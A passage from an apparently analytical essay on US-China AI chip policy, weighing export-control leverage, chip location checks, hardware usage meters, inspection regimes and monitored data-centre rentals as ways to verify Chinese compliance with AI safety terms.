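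China's response to American calls for a slowdown already shows distrust. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) accuses the American executives of using safety to protect their market dominance, and says their companies were still expanding their computing power and releasing new models. The newspaper is state-run and has its own reasons to discredit them, but the suspicion is understandable. Under Amodei's plan, China would accept limits on AI while the United States continued to withhold chips. Amodei thinks the controls make it safer for America to slow down, but Chinese leaders could see the plan as a request to stay behind.

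The controls might also give Washington leverage. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told China Money Network that Beijing should stop a "spiral of additional export controls" and negotiate intensively with the friendlier members of Trump's team. But China would be negotiating mainly to prevent further controls. Washington has not publicly offered it specific chips in return for specific safety measures. Without such an offer, China can't get more chips by cooperating on safety.

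The leverage will also shrink as China makes more of its own chips. In the summer of 2026, Asia Times reported a consensus among Chinese commentators that further American controls would only push the country's companies towards self-sufficiency. It also reported that China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries. If China builds a separate supply chain and its own group of AI partners, the United States will have less to bargain with and will be less able to see what Chinese developers are doing.

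### Selling chips on monitored terms

An alternative is to sell China a limited number of advanced chips as long as inspectors or the hardware can confirm that China is keeping to agreed terms. The H200 licences put conditions on sales, but they don't require Beijing to change its AI policies.

Location checks are one possible condition. Chatham House reports that the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make companies verify that AI chips remain in authorised places. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server, because the signal has to travel both ways. Slow equipment can only make the chip seem farther away than it is.

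A location check could help catch a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia but has gone to Shanghai. It would be less useful for chips that Washington has agreed to sell to China. A 1,000-kilometre limit can't distinguish a shopping company's data centre from a military one in the same city, and even a more precise check would not reveal who was using the chip remotely.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways to monitor chips, verify their owners' claims or enforce limits. The table shows five monitoring methods.

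| Method | What it can check | Readiness in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre records | Which chips a customer used and for how long | Usable now | Each provider sees only its own customers |
| Power monitoring | Whether a large computing site is running | Usable now for rough detection | Climate simulations and other work also use a lot of power |
| Workload classification | Whether a job looks like AI training | Usable now if the data centre cooperates | Not proven against deliberate disguise |
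| Customer checks | Who is renting the chips | Possible soon | A customer can divide its work among providers |
| Meters built into chips | How many calculations a chip has done | Needs research and development | No working prototypes |

Workload classification uses patterns in a data centre's power use, network traffic and chip activity to infer what kind of job it is running. In tests, classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but that could still produce many false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 jobs are AI training and the classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds, it will flag nearly all the training jobs and about 50 of the others, so only about one alarm in six will be correct. Since companies train AI models for many harmless reasons, even a correct alarm would not show that anyone had broken the terms.

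A meter on the chip would give more direct evidence. One design adds thousands of small security blocks, each with a usage allowance that falls with every authorised calculation. When the allowance runs out, the block stops the chip from working until the owner gets a new licence. Even with 10,000 blocks, the meters would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed case to monitor everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. The H100 already has counters that record its calculations, but engineers built them for finding faults, so a determined owner might be able to tamper with them.

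Ansari does not expect any design to be unbreakable. A more realistic aim is to make tampering leave evidence, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does by sealing nuclear equipment. Inspectors would have to visit often enough to notice a broken seal, and governments would have to agree on what happens when they find one.

A meter could show that a training run exceeded the size the two governments had agreed on, but not whether the finished model was safe or what its developer intended to do with it. Inspectors in wartime Spain could compare the oil that arrived with the oil the country used, but measuring how much a chip has calculated reveals little about what the results are for. To check whether a model was safe, outside experts would have to test the model itself. The testing methods that Bessent wants to exchange could help, if China allowed the tests.

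### What China would have to accept

China would have to let foreigners inspect some of its most important data centres, and rely on chips that might stop working if an American licence expired. Chinese officials discouraged purchases of the H20 over security worries in 2025. A chip with a usage allowance would give them a stronger reason to worry, because Washington could use the allowance to shut down Chinese companies during a trade dispute as well as to enforce a safety agreement.

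Shared control could reduce that danger. Sastry and colleagues include multiparty control among the possible ways to prevent risky training runs. A very large run could require permission from several parties, so no government could authorise it alone. If American companies accepted the same rule, China would gain some influence over American training, which might make the arrangement more attractive to Beijing but much less attractive to Washington.

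A limit on China's total compute would have to include Huawei's chips. Otherwise, a developer could use its monitored American chips for ordinary business and train a dangerous model on Chinese ones. China would therefore have to open part of its chip industry to inspection, as well as its imports.

There may not be much time to arrange this. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop meters, and another four years to deploy them widely enough. If they started at the end of 2026, the meters would be in wide use between about 2032 and 2034. By then China may be making far more of its own advanced chips. Ansari warns that the period in which a few manufacturers could introduce such a system may be no longer than the time needed to develop it.

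Rented compute is easier to monitor now. A data centre in Malaysia can already record how many chips a Chinese customer uses, and its owner can end the contract if the customer breaks the terms. Under the November rule, many data centres need an American licence to serve Chinese companies on a large scale. Washington could grant those licences on condition that data centres keep usage records and customers allow outside tests of any frontier model they train there.

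Chinese companies would lose some privacy and might split their work among several providers to avoid the tests. But they have been willing to rent American chips abroad even while Beijing kept most H200s out of the mainland, so monitored rentals may be easier for both governments to accept than inspections inside China.
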